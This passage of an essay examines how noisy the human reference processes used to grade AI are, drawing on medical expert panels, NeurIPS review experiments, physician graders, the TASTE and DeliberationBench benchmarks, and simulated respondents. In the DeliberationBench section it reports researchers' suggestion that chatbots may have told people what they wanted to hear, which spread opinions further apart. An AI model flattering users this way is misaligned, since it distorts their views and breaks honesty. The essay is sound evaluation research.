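Shekelle and colleagues also applied each panel's criteria to real patients who had undergone the procedures. The proportion of operations that counted as inappropriate varied by 100% depending on the panel, meaning the highest estimate was about twice the lowest. The proportion that counted as necessary varied by 20%.

When a verdict is rare, two panels can agree on most cases and still produce very different rates. If 5% of a hospital's operations count as overuse under one panel's criteria and 10% under another's, the two sets of criteria could agree on 95% of operations, but the second estimate of overuse is double the first. An estimate of how often a chatbot gives dangerous advice would be just as sensitive to the choice of panel if dangerous answers were rare.

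Shekelle and colleagues concluded that the criteria may be useful for comparing populations, but that doctors shouldn't rely on them alone to decide a patient's care. This is reasonable, because when one panel's criteria are applied to two hospitals, much of the panel's strictness affects both equally and cancels out of the comparison, but it still matters for a patient whose operation one panel would approve and another would reject.

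The experiment used three panels, which give only a rough estimate of the variance between panels, as the hysterectomy results show. The panels also shared a list of scenarios, so the results can't show how much the verdicts depended on how the list was written.

### Changing the members or the format

*Reproducibility of measures of overuse of cataract surgery by three physician panels* (1999) compared deliberately different panels. One panel consisted entirely of ophthalmologists, and the other two included several specialties. One of the mixed panels met and the other worked by mail. All three rated 2,894 scenarios, and the researchers then matched 1,020 real operations to those scenarios.

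| Panel | Scenarios rated inappropriate | Real operations: appropriate | Uncertain | Inappropriate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists | 0.4% | 92% | 8% | 0.1% |
| Mixed, met in person | 6.6% | 92% | 7% | 1.9% |
| Mixed, by mail | 7.3% | 70% | 26% | 3.5% |

Across the full list of 2,894 scenarios, the mixed panel that met found about 16 times as many inappropriate uses as the ophthalmologists did. The two panels still appeared to agree perfectly on the share of real operations that were appropriate, but those operations covered only 259 of the scenarios, and few of them were of the kind that divided the panels. The paper suggests that the apparent agreement may reflect how little overuse there was among these patients. Weighted kappa for all three panels across the scenarios was 0.53.

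A process can therefore look reliable on common cases and much less reliable on unusual ones. A benchmark of difficult or adversarial questions is closer to the full list of scenarios than to the ordinary patients.

There was only one panel of each kind, so the third panel's doubts may have come from more cautious members rather than from the mail format. A separate comparison of mail-only and in-person panels, on the same two procedures that Shekelle and colleagues used, found little sign that the format matters. Kappa between the two formats was 0.57 for inappropriate heart procedures, 0.70 for inappropriate hysterectomies and 0.76 for necessary heart procedures. Panels of the same kind had agreed about as well (0.52, 0.51 and 0.83, respectively).

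That comparison also shows that outright contradictions are rare. No heart case was rated inappropriate under one method and appropriate or necessary under the other, and only 3 of 636 hysterectomies were. Most of the disagreements must have been between "inappropriate" and "uncertain". A score that weights every mismatch equally hides this, which is a good reason to keep the original ratings as well as the verdicts.

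The mix of specialties has a more predictable effect. In *Effect of Specialty and Nationality on Panel Judgments of the Appropriateness*, Bernstein, Lazaro and colleagues (2001) analysed a panel of 13 surgeons and cardiologists from five European countries, who rated 842 reasons for treating narrowed heart arteries. Surgeons perform bypass operations, while cardiologists perform angioplasty, which widens the artery with a balloon. Each specialty rated its own procedure higher than the other specialty did. Depending on the patient's condition, surgeons rated angioplasty 0.64 to 1.22 points lower than cardiologists did on the nine-point scale, and bypass surgery up to 0.69 points higher.

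If a nine-member panel had six surgeons instead of three, a gap of 1.22 points would lower its mean rating for angioplasty by about 0.4 points (1.22 × 3 / 9). The RAND/UCLA method uses the median, but a similar shift could move many borderline scenarios across a cut-off. If organisers give all panels the same mix of specialties, as stratified sampling does, they replace this source of noise with a bias that the panels all share.

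Nationality had no clear effect. The Spanish members rated angioplasty higher than average for three of four conditions, but their ratings of bypass surgery were similar to everyone else's. With 13 people from five countries, the result could easily reflect the opinions of two or three individuals. Bernstein and colleagues call their work a pilot study.

Panel members may also differ from the doctors whose work they judge. Chan, Brindis and colleagues (2011), in *Concordance of physician ratings with the appropriate use criteria for coronary revascularization*, asked 85 practising cardiologists at ten American institutions to rate 68 situations that an official panel had already rated. The panel hadn't yet published its verdicts. The cardiologists' median rating fell in the panel's category for 57 of the 68 (84%):

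- 34 of the 36 that the panel called appropriate
- 16 of the 22 that it called uncertain
- 7 of the 10 that it called inappropriate

A median of 85 ratings contains little random error, so most of the 11 mismatches probably come from noise in the panel or from lasting differences between panel members and ordinary cardiologists. Results from a single panel aren't enough to distinguish these two causes.

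Individual cardiologists' weighted kappas with the panel ranged from 0.05, hardly better than chance, to 0.76. Even where the group's median matched the panel's verdict, the cardiologists often disagreed among themselves. A developer takes a much bigger risk by hiring one cardiologist to write an answer key than by convening a panel.

### Repeating the ratings

*Panellist Consistency in the Assessment of Medical Appropriateness* (McDonnell, Meijler et al., 1996) describes a Dutch panel whose members rated 1,126 reasons for angioplasty or bypass surgery in two rounds. Individual members were slightly inconsistent, but the panel as a whole was very consistent, which is some evidence that averaging steadies experts' ratings. Agreement rose between the rounds, and many ratings moved from the uncertain middle of the scale to a definite verdict.

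As with crowds, agreement within a panel is weak evidence that another panel would reach the same conclusion, because the members may only have moved towards the view of their most persuasive colleague.

*The appropriateness method has acceptable reliability and validity for assessing overuse* (Lawson, Gibbons and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 37 studies of the method as applied to surgery. Kappa was 0.64 to 0.81 for repeated ratings and 0.52 to 0.83 between panels. The two ranges cover partly different operations, so they can't be compared directly to estimate how much noise convening new people adds. The range between panels covers only bypass surgery and hysterectomy and has the same endpoints as the heart results from 1998, so the review probably adds little independent evidence about how well panels replicate.

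The panels' classifications for heart procedures were checked against patient outcomes, an outside check that most reference processes lack. Patients had better outcomes when their treatment matched the panels' classification. This supports the validity of the panels' judgment as well as its reliability, although sicker patients or worse hospitals could explain part of the link.

### Two committees for one conference

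The largest parallel panels come from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, which in 2014 was still called NIPS. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), by that year's programme chairs, describes the experiment:

1. From 1,678 submissions, the chairs chose 170 for two separate reviews.
2. They divided the reviewers into two committees at random. They divided the area chairs, who oversee the reviewers, by hand so that both committees covered the necessary expertise.
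3. Each committee reviewed the papers independently, and authors wrote a separate reply to each.
4. The conference accepted a paper if either committee wanted it.

Four papers dropped out. *Peer Review and The NIPS Experiment* reports that both committees accepted 22 of the remaining 166 papers and both rejected 101, so they disagreed on 43. The organisers repeated the experiment in 2021, when the conference was more than five times as large.

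| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees reviewed | 166 | 882 |
| Average acceptance rate | 26% | 23% |
| Decisions that differed | 26% | 23% |
| Differences expected from random decisions | 39% | 35% |
| Kappa | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Acceptances that the other committee rejected | 49% | about 51% |

(Some of these figures are new calculations from the published counts and rates. NeurIPS (2021) reports the improvement over random decisions as 31% in 2014 and 35% in 2021. This is kappa under another name, and the small difference for 2014 comes from rounding the acceptance rate.)

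The committees disagreed on only about a quarter of papers, but roughly half of the accepted papers would have been different if the organisers had run the process again. As with the heart panels, the second share is higher because acceptance was the rarer verdict and most of the agreement was about rejections. Committees choosing at random would have replaced about three-quarters of the accepted papers.

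The 95% interval for the 2014 kappa is about 0.16 to 0.50, too wide for the two years to establish a trend. But they don't support the idea that growth made the process more arbitrary, which is the question in the title of *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field* (2023).

That paper's analysis suggests that a more selective conference would be more arbitrary. A simple model shows the same pattern if each committee gives papers scores with a bell-shaped distribution and accepts those above a cut-off. To match the 2021 result, the two committees' scores must correlate at about 0.56. With the same correlation, 31% of accepted papers would change if the conference accepted half of all submissions, and 64% would change if it accepted one in ten. This happens because a higher cut-off leaves more of the accepted papers close to it, where noise can change the decision,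 even though the best papers are no harder to judge in this model.

The organisers' own recalculation is consistent with this. When they counted as rejected every accepted paper that reviewers had marked as a candidate for demotion, the improvement over random decisions fell from 35% to 25%. When they instead counted the borderline rejections as accepted, it stayed at 35%.

NeurIPS warns that authors may have behaved differently during the 2021 experiment, which could have skewed the results somewhat. But sampling error is small with 882 papers, and the two experiments produced closely matching results.

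NeurIPS committees have lower kappas than the medical panels, perhaps partly because fewer people judge each item. In 2014 each paper had an area chair and at least three reviewers, while the medical panels had nine members. As a rough guide, the Spearman–Brown formula predicts that tripling the number of independent judges would raise a reliability of 0.35 to about 0.62. The real gain would probably be smaller, because reviewers who discuss a paper with the same area chair don't make independent errors.

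Adding more judges would also not resolve disagreements between experts who want different things from a paper. NeurIPS's *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions* finds that even co-authors disagree about the quality of their own papers, and suggests that there may be no objectively right answer. In that case, a program that predicts acceptances would be learning the average taste of the field, and even if it learned that taste perfectly, it would still mispredict many of a single committee's decisions.

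### Physicians who grade AI

Experts who grade AI answers usually work alone, so most published figures compare individuals. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is a set of medical conversations with lists of criteria for a good answer. An AI grader checks whether each answer meets the criteria, and OpenAI tested the grader against physicians who made the same checks.

The usual score for these comparisons is *macro F1*. For each verdict, F1 is twice the number of items on which both parties gave that verdict, divided by the total number of times the two parties gave it. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". As *ClinConsensus* explains, giving the two verdicts equal weight makes the score less sensitive to an imbalance between them. If a physician marks 90 of 100 criteria as met and a grader marks all 100 as met, they agree 90% of the time. F1 is 0.95 for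 "met" and 0 for "not met", so macro F1 is only 0.47. For the heart panels, agreement is 95% and macro F1 is about 0.76.

According to *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026), physicians disagreed on about 22.5% of cases. Their macro F1 against one another ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 across the benchmark's themes, while an AI grader, GPT-4.1, scored 0.709 against them. The paper argues that the grader's score mostly reflects disagreement among the physicians, which limits how high any grader can score.

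Disagreement among physicians does impose a ceiling, but as with repeated polls, the ceiling is higher than their agreement with each other. If two physicians agree on 77.5% of cases, the ceiling on percentage agreement with one of them is between 77.5% and about 87%. GPT-4.1 had matched a typical physician on this measure, but it could still have had a good deal of room to improve.

Better questions would reduce disagreement only a little. Physicians had about 2.5 times the odds of disagreeing when a case involved uncertainty that could have been reduced, for instance by giving more context. But this kind of uncertainty explained 3.4% of the variation in disagreement.

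On 52 cases that HealthBench shares with *JHealthBench-L*, the Japanese benchmark described earlier, AI graders working in English scored 0.667 to 0.674 against HealthBench's physicians, who scored 0.728 against each other. The graders fell slightly short of even the lower standard.

The same benchmark shows how a human baseline can look too good. Its two Japanese physicians had a macro F1 of 0.756 with each other, but scored 0.858 and 0.898 against the final answer key. The key was based on their own labels, so it used their shared label when they agreed and necessarily matched one of them when they disagreed. Each physician's score therefore partly reflects agreement with their own answers, and a third physician would probably score lower.

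### Safety researchers who judge proposals

Developers who want AI to do safety research need to know whether it can recognise a good idea. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests this with 92 pairs of research proposals, asking models which proposal in each pair experienced AI safety researchers preferred. The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' favourite 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers.

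The human judgments came from ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety. An AI model had written 135 proposals for 45 research questions. For each question, four researchers separately scored three proposals from 1 to 5 and stated how confident they were. They then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores.

At first the researchers hardly agreed. The table shows how often one researcher's preference between two answers to the same question matched the preferences of the two researchers in the other discussion pair.

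| Preferences included | Agreement |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion, at least 2 points apart | 83% |

Discussion didn't improve agreement overall, only among the judgments researchers felt strongly about, which were fewer than a fifth of the total. The 83% comes from just 18 pairs. To get a larger benchmark, Baig and colleagues also compared proposals that answered different questions, kept the pairs that met the same strict conditions, and limited each proposal to ten appearances.

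The correct answer for each pair is the preference of a single researcher. One person supplied 38 of the 92 answers, and three people supplied 79. The benchmark therefore depends heavily on the taste of a few people, and most of its answers could change if three different researchers were the ones who felt confident.

To estimate human performance, the researchers compared each person's answer about a pair of proposals with scores from people who had not discussed those proposals with that person. Often nobody else had scored both proposals, so they took the two scores from different people and treated the higher score as a preference. After they dropped seven ties, 77.4% of the implied preferences matched the answers across the remaining 85 pairs.

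The 77% figure may be too low because the two scores come from different people, which adds noise. A strict researcher may give the better proposal a 3 while a lenient one gives the worse proposal a 4. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. The figure may also be too high, because Baig and colleagues tested their filters on the same judgments they used to estimate human performance, and filters that look best on one dataset usually do somewhat worse on the next.

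The 77% measures how well one set of human scores predicts another person's preference, so it is also not a noise ceiling. If the two sets of judgments were equivalent, the ceiling would be between 77% and 87%. They weren't quite equivalent, because the answers, unlike the comparison scores, had to come from confident researchers.

All of these numbers are imprecise because there are so few pairs. The usual 95% interval is about 69% to 86% for the human figure and 50% to 70% for Fable 5. The 17-point gap has an interval of roughly 4 to 31 points, assuming the pairs are independent.

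However, the pairs are far from independent, because they involve only 50 proposals. Four of these appear in ten pairs each, so one odd opinion about any of the four can affect ten answers. If the 92 pairs contain only as much information as 46 independent ones, the interval for the gap runs from about −2 to 36 points. Baig and colleagues also removed every pair that included one of those four proposals. On the remaining 52 pairs, human agreement was about 70% and Fable 5 scored 62%, a gap well within the margin of error. Dropping pairs at random instead gave human agreement between 70% and 82%, so the result also depended on which pairs were dropped.

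The benchmark can't rank the models reliably either. If 19 programs guessed independently on 92 pairs, their scores would have a standard deviation of about 5 points, and the best would typically score about 60%. The 19 models tested had a standard deviation of 5 points and a best score of 60%. Fable 5 may still have some ability, because its score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned more, and it improved by the same amount when it scored proposals one at a time.

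Much of the gap between Fable 5 and the researchers comes from 18 pairs in which both proposals answer the same question. When Fable 5 could see the question, it scored 31% on these pairs and 69% on the other 74 pairs. The researchers scored 82% and 76%. The instructions told everyone to judge each proposal on its own merits, not on how well it answered the question, but the models tended to reward the more direct answer. The models therefore failed to follow the researchers' standard, but this is a narrower failure than a general lack of research judgment.

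The comparison also favours the humans in one respect, because they had discussed the proposals with a colleague before settling on their answers, whereas each model worked alone.

An analysis of 129 disagreements from the discussions suggests how much better agreement could become. In 17% of them one researcher had misread the proposal, and in another 6% both found the text confusing. More careful reading and clearer writing could remove much of that. But 23% came from different expectations about how AI systems behave and 21% from different views of what makes a project worthwhile. These differences could persist however many times the researchers met. (An AI model did the classification, so the percentages are approximate.)

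Testing new models on the same 92 answers can't show whether other researchers would have given those answers. The closest thing to a second run is a set of judgments that Baig and colleagues collected on 24 more questions, with four of the original ten researchers and a slightly different way of generating proposals. Agreement was much lower, and they left those judgments out of the benchmark.

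## Correcting and comparing AI scores

A chatbot that discusses taxes or climate policy will sometimes change its users' minds. That can be fine, for example if it told them something true, so developers need a way to tell good influence from bad. DeliberationBench uses the deliberative poll as its standard. Hewitt and colleagues reason that a chatbot's influence is less worrying if it moves opinion the same way as balanced briefings and discussion with other citizens. But each poll behind the benchmark took place only once, so nobody knows how closely a second poll would have matched the first.

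### DeliberationBench

The answer key comes from four polls by Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab.

| Poll | US participants | Proposals used |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes and benefits (2019) | 523 | 9 |
| Climate and energy (2021) | 962 | 12 |
| Voting and elections (2022) | 582 | 8 |
| Behaviour of AI chatbots (2023) | 393 | 36 |

Hewitt and colleagues then recruited 4,088 Americans online and randomly assigned each to one of 12 topics and one of six models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Llama 4 Scout). Participants rated the topic's proposals from 0 to 10, talked to the model for about ten minutes, and rated the proposals again. Three-quarters discussed their assigned topic. The rest talked about travel, as a control group to show whether chatting with an AI changes opinions regardless of the subject.

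For each proposal, the researchers compared the average change after these conversations with the average change in the original poll. The two were positively associated for the 29 proposals on US policy (p = 0.02) and for the 36 on chatbots (p = 0.01). They found no significant association in the control group, but that group was a third as large, so its average changes were noisier and an association would have been harder to detect.

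One difference from the polls was that opinions became slightly more spread out after people talked to a model, rather than less. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear. Part of the difference may also come from the polls asking people the same questions twice. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) found that in two of the Deliberative Democracy Lab's international forums, opinions also converged in control groups that only answered the survey twice.

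### What the correlation could mean

Hewitt and colleagues note that noise in both the polls and their own experiment lowers the correlations, so the true association is probably stronger. How much stronger depends on the reliability of the polls, which is unknown.

This illustration uses an observed correlation of 0.4. The published p-values would correspond to roughly that correlation if all the proposals were independent, but proposals on the same topic are not independent.

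The noise in the AI experiment is easier to estimate. About 256 people discussed each topic with one of the six models, or about 43 per model. On the chatbot proposals, individual ratings changed by 1.3 points on average, which suggests a standard deviation of about 1.6. The standard error of an average shift is therefore 0.10 points for the six models together and 0.25 for a single model. If the true shifts have a standard deviation of 0.3 points across proposals, the experiment's reliability is about 0.9 for the six models together and 0.6 for one.

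The next table combines these figures with three assumed reliabilities for the polls, using the formulas given earlier.

| Assumed poll reliability | Ceiling without noise in the experiment | Ceiling for six models together | Ceiling for one model | Corrected value of 0.4 (six models) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| 0.6 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| 0.8 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.47 |

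In all three cases, the models' influence would resemble the average poll's but differ from it considerably. Even at the highest corrected value, 0.67, the models would account for only 44% of the stable variance in how polls shift opinion. A score of 0.4 would be the highest any model could be expected to reach only if the polls' reliability were as low as 0.18. The Texas electricity polls correlated at 0.78 on average, which would make the bottom row the most plausible, but they covered only one topic and ten indices.

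The small number of proposals adds uncertainty. With 36 independent proposals, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.4 runs from 0.08 to 0.64. If the polls' reliability is 0.6, the corrected value could be anywhere from 0.11 to 0.88.

Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, describe their benchmark as a warning system, in which a correlation of zero or below is a cause for concern. They don't want developers to aim for a correlation of 1. They also acknowledge that they have to assume another random sample of the public would not have changed its mind in a dramatically different way.

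This assumption matters for a warning system too, because noise pulls correlations towards zero. Suppose the polls' reliability is 0.4 and a developer tests one model on 36 proposals. Even a model that matched the average poll perfectly would fail to show a significant positive correlation about one time in eight. A model with a true correlation of 0.5 would fail about 70% of the time. A result near zero might therefore mean that the model has a bad influence, or just that the test is weak.

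### What existing data can show

Some of the polls' noise can be estimated without holding another event. Suppose individual opinions in the 2023 chatbot poll changed with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, and the stable average shifts have a standard deviation of 0.5 across proposals. With 393 participants, the standard error of each shift is 0.13, so sampling error alone would leave a reliability of 0.94. But if different experts, briefing materials and dates would add variation with a standard deviation of about 0.4 points, the reliability is 0.59. The individual data can be used to check the 0.94, but not to measure the variation between events that lowers it to 0.59.

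Data on the discussion groups would help fill part of the gap. In the Lab's online polls, participants meet in randomly assigned rooms of about 5 to 12 people. Goyal and colleagues linked transcripts from 116 rooms at a 2021 event to the participants' survey answers. Participants tended to move further towards a proposal when people in their room spoke more favourably about it, especially when the speakers gave good reasons. Those who said nothing about the proposal also moved, though slightly less. The study is observational, but it suggests that opinion shifts depend partly on who happens to speak. Resampling whole rooms, as described earlier, would include this effect in the noise estimate.

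The 2023 poll also has three partial replications. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes it as four independent deliberations, with separately recruited samples of 336 people in Brazil, 402 in Germany, 414 in Spain and 393 in the United States. DeliberationBench uses only the American results. Correlating the shifts across the four countries would be an easy first check for noise, although low correlations could also reflect real differences between the countries.

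The poll's control group included 238 Americans who answered both surveys but weren't invited to deliberate. Subtracting their average change from the participants' average change removes the effects of news and of answering the questions twice. It also adds the control group's sampling error, which in the example above would raise the standard error of each shift from 0.13 to 0.21. Researchers who make this adjustment should recalculate the ceiling.

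None of these checks shows how much the results depend on the choice of experts, the briefing materials or the date. Measuring that requires new polls on the same proposals. Kroner Dale and colleagues already want a continual supply of polls to keep the benchmark up to date. If organisers repeated ten or twenty old proposals in each new poll, with new experts and a newly written booklet, these polls would also show how repeatable the results are. The repeats should come soon after the originals, because a late repeat would mix noise with the kind of change that led Hewitt and colleagues to leave out immigration, where too much had changed since the last poll.

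### Rankings that depend on one run

Dividing every model's score by the same ceiling can't change the models' ranking. If something peculiar to the run made that ranking wrong, it will still be wrong after the correction.

Suppose a poll on four proposals about chatbots, two of them about privacy, is run twice. In the first run, an unusually persuasive privacy expert raises support for both privacy proposals by 0.4 points more than the long-run average. In the second, a less persuasive expert raises it by 0.4 points less than that average. Model A makes people slightly too keen on privacy, and model B makes them not quite keen enough.

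| Change in support | Average of many runs | First run | Second run | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit use of past chats | +0.5 | +0.9 | +0.1 | +0.8 | +0.2 |
| Limit use of browsing history | +0.1 | +0.5 | −0.3 | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| Allow offensive jokes | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Allow humanlike personalities | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The correlation with the first run is 1.00 for model A and 0.34 for model B. With the second run, it is 0.21 for A and 0.98 for B. Yet both models differ from the average of many runs by the same amount, 0.15 points per proposal. A developer with only the first run would conclude that A is far better.

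Adding questions doesn't solve this. If the benchmark had 100 proposals that followed the same pattern, the scores would be identical and their confidence intervals much narrower. In general, the variance of one model's lead over another is:

variance of the lead = question-level variance / *N* + run-level variance / *K*

Here *N* is the number of questions and *K* is the number of runs. If the question-level variance is 1 and the run-level variance is 0.01, the standard error of the lead with one run is 0.16 for 65 questions and 0.11 for 650. It stays above 0.10 however many questions are added. A second run lowers that limit to 0.07.

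How a shared shift affects rankings depends on the score used. If the expert had moved every proposal's rating by 0.4 points, the average gaps would have changed but not the correlations. Shifts confined to one topic affect both.

Hewitt and colleagues found no significant overall differences in how the six models changed people's opinions, but this is weak evidence that the models are alike. With 43 people per model on each topic, the difference between two models on one proposal has a standard error of about 0.35 points, so the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about one point or more. Similarly, TASTE, the benchmark of safety research proposals, has too few items and judges to rank models.

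### Comparing a model with one more rater

Developers often want to know whether an AI judge can replace a human one. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, answer this by comparing the model with each rater in turn. The test needs at least three raters and 50 to 100 items that they have all judged:

1. Set one rater aside.
2. On each item, check whether the model or the excluded rater agrees better with the remaining raters. A tie counts for both.
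3. Calculate how often the model does at least as well as the rater, and how often the rater does at least as well as the model.
4. Test whether the model's rate is significantly higher than the rater's rate minus a margin, ε, which allows for the lower cost of using a model.
5. Repeat this for every rater, with a correction for making several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

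Suppose the model agrees with the others better than Ana does on 15 of 100 items, worse on 20 and equally well on 65. The model's rate is then 80% and Ana's is 85%. With ε at 0.2, the model counts as beating Ana (p = 0.006 before the correction), even though she did slightly better. With ε at 0.1, it doesn't (p = 0.20). The result can therefore depend on how much accuracy a developer is willing to give up to save money. Developers can reasonably make that choice, but they need to state it.

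Calderon and colleagues applied the test to six models and ten datasets. The best models, such as GPT-4o, passed on eight. To compare models, they recommend averaging each model's rates from step 3, because counting the raters a model beat ignores how large each win was.

The test makes good use of human disagreement, but passing it only shows that the model is about as good as one more rater of the same kind. The speaking-assessment system described earlier did better than 81% of individual raters but was still well below the noise ceiling. All the raters also worked from the same instructions in the same run, so the test can't show whether the model would still pass with a new group. Developers could check this by comparing the model and the original raters with a separately recruited second group.

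### Sorting items by human agreement

An overall score can hide where a model goes wrong. *Beyond Correlation* (Elangovan, Ko and colleagues, 2024) recommends grouping items by how much the human raters agreed and scoring each group separately. In one of its datasets, five people judged whether one sentence follows from another. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha between pairs of humans, and between Claude 3 Sonnet's most common answer and the human majority.

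| Items | Share of items | Human with human | Model with human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agreed | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of the five agreed | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Fewer agreed | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

The model does worse than a human on the clear items but seems to do as well overall, because it makes up the difference on the unclear ones. The comparison favours the model on those items because a majority is less noisy than an individual. Elangovan and colleagues show with simulated data that even random labels can appear to match humans if enough items are unclear.

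However, the row for unanimous items exaggerates the model's weakness. The humans score 1.00 there only because the researchers selected items on which those humans agreed, and a sixth person would not have agreed every time. The published shares allow a fairer comparison. Any four of the five raters are unanimous on about 63% of items (58% plus a fifth of the 25% with one dissenter), and the fifth rater agrees with them on 92% of those (58 / 63). The model agrees with the four on about 88% of the same items. It is therefore about 4 points worse than a new human on these items, not the 11 points suggested by comparing its 89% on unanimous items with the humans' 100%.

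Errors on clear items matter more for judging a model, because noise can't explain them. If 99% of people would call an answer dangerous and the model calls it safe, a second run of the human reference process would almost certainly confirm the mistake. A benchmark that reports clear items separately gives developers results they can act on, even when they have only one run.

### The grading scale

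The rating scale can also change the result. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six models rate the same 150 items from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100. All raters could use fractions, so the three scales were in principle equivalent.

They measured agreement with the *intraclass correlation*, which, unlike ordinary correlation, also falls if one side gives systematically higher scores. The correlation between the average human rating and the average model rating was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100. The human averages were highly reliable on every scale (0.941 to 0.957), so human noise explains little of the difference. Correcting for noise in both the human and model ratings raises the correlations to about 0.90, 0.85 and 0.88.

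The scale also affected the models' rankings. DeepSeek-v3.2 agreed with the humans more than Mistral-7B did on the 0–5 scale (0.696 against 0.596) but slightly less on the 0–100 scale (0.624 against 0.643). GPT-4o had the highest agreement on all three scales.

The overall figures average over large differences between types of question. Agreement on the 0–5 scale was 0.891 for moral choices but only 0.517 for open-ended conversations. On the conversations, the human averages had a reliability of 0.90 and the model averages only 0.63. Much of the shortfall in agreement comes from the models disagreeing with each other, but even after correction, agreement rises only to about 0.69. Each type had just 25 items, so small differences between scales may not recur. It is safest for developers to avoid comparing scores from different scales or applying a ceiling from one scale to scores on another.

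### Dividing by people's own consistency

Another way to allow for noise is to divide a model's accuracy by how consistently people repeat their own answers. Joon Sung Park and colleagues did this in a 2024 study now titled *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. They interviewed about 1,000 Americans and had a language model answer survey questions as each of them. The simulations matched people's answers 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. For example, a simulation would score 85% if it matched 68% of a person's answers and the person repeated 80% of them.

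A good enough model could score above 100% on this measure. If a person gives their usual answer to a yes-or-no question 90% of the time, two of their answers will match 82% of the time. A model that always predicts the usual answer will be right 90% of the time, so its normalised score is 90/82, or 110%. Where people repeat 80% of their answers to yes-or-no questions, the highest accuracy a model could reach is between 80% and 89%. A simulation with 68% accuracy has therefore reached between 77% and 85% of that ceiling.

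The problem is worse for correlations. In the study's economic games, people's choices two weeks apart correlated at 0.44, so the ceiling for predicting one set of choices is √0.44, or 0.66. If researchers divided a simulation's correlation of 0.40 by 0.44, it would appear to reach 91% of the ceiling, but the correct figure is 60%.

The updated study reran the simulations with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and compared their consistency with that of 200 participants.

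| | People, two weeks apart | Simulations, run twice |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer to survey questions | 80% | 96% |
| Same answer to personality questions | 58% | 92% |
| Same choice in economic games | 53% | 89% |

Noise in the simulations is now a minor problem compared with noise in people. The simulations' consistency isn't evidence of accuracy, though, since a model can repeat the same mistake every time. It also means they don't waver as people do, which helps them predict each person's most likely answer but makes them less realistic as imitations.

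When a model predicts individuals' answers, the relevant noise is each person's own inconsistency. This noise is mostly irrelevant when a model predicts a poll result, because it largely cancels out in the average.

### Simulating the deliberation itself

If AI systems could imitate a deliberative poll, organisers could repeat the poll thousands of times at little cost and measure the noise directly. Jang and colleagues tested this against the 2017 poll on the Shin-Kori reactors. They built 498 simulated participants from the survey records of real respondents, then had them read summaries of both sides' arguments and debate in groups of six. They ran the simulation with six models.

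Among real participants who took a side, support for resuming construction of the reactors rose from 57.0% to 59.3% after they studied the issue, and was 59.2% after they deliberated. In the six simulations, support started between 29% and 89%, depending on the model, and ended between 31% and 49%, so a majority opposed the reactors in every simulation, unlike in the real panel.

Noise in the real poll is unlikely to explain this. The closest simulation finished 10 points lower than the real panel, and the others were further away. Sampling error in a panel of about 500 people is only around 2 points, so a second real panel would have needed some unusual experts or events to finish that low. Jang and colleagues also found much the same results when the simulated participants couldn't see each other's arguments, so their opinions changed mostly for reasons other than discussion. Repeating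 the simulation would therefore measure the noise of a different process from the real poll.

The real result was also a poor test of whether a simulation can predict change, because opinion hardly moved. A program that repeated everyone's first answer would have been off by about 2 points, a smaller error than any of the models made. The simulations came closer to the real panel when the researchers reminded each simulated participant of the real respondent's first answer, mostly because the simulated participants then stuck to it. A better test would use several polls with large shifts in different directions.

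This matters for DeliberationBench because it aims to replace most of its human experiments with simulated users, and to recruit people only when a simulation gives an unusual result. Simulating a conversation with a chatbot may be easier than simulating a group debate, and DeliberationBench plans to check the method against its human data. But even an accurate simulation would make only the AI side of the comparison cheaper and less noisy, and the polls would still be single runs.

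### What to report

An evaluation that grades AI against a human process should publish enough for readers to judge how much the score depends on one run. The right-hand column shows what DeliberationBench could report for its chatbot proposals, using the illustrative figures above.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Number of runs, with dates | One, in October 2023 |
| Sources of variation that the noise estimate covers | Participants and discussion rooms |
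| Sources that it leaves out | Experts, briefing materials and date |
| Ceiling, with its interval | 0.60 to 0.85, assuming a poll reliability of 0.4 to 0.8 |
| Raw score, with its interval | 0.40 (0.08 to 0.64) |
| Corrected score, with its interval | 0.47 to 0.67, or 0.10 to above 1 once the interval for the raw score is included |

The last row is not very informative, but a single corrected score of 0.54 would suggest more precision than the data have. Researchers who have to assume the reliability should give a range and the value at which their conclusion would change. For example, a score of 0.4 would reach the ceiling at a reliability of 0.18.

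Researchers should also publish each question's result separately for every run and, where privacy allows, for every discussion group or rater. Others could then recalculate the ceiling when somebody repeats the poll. If the evaluation ranks models, researchers should report how often the leading model stays ahead when they resample whole groups and topics, and whether it also leads in a second run, if there is one. With only one run, they can say only that the leading model best matched that particular poll.

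## What agreement at the ceiling does and does not show

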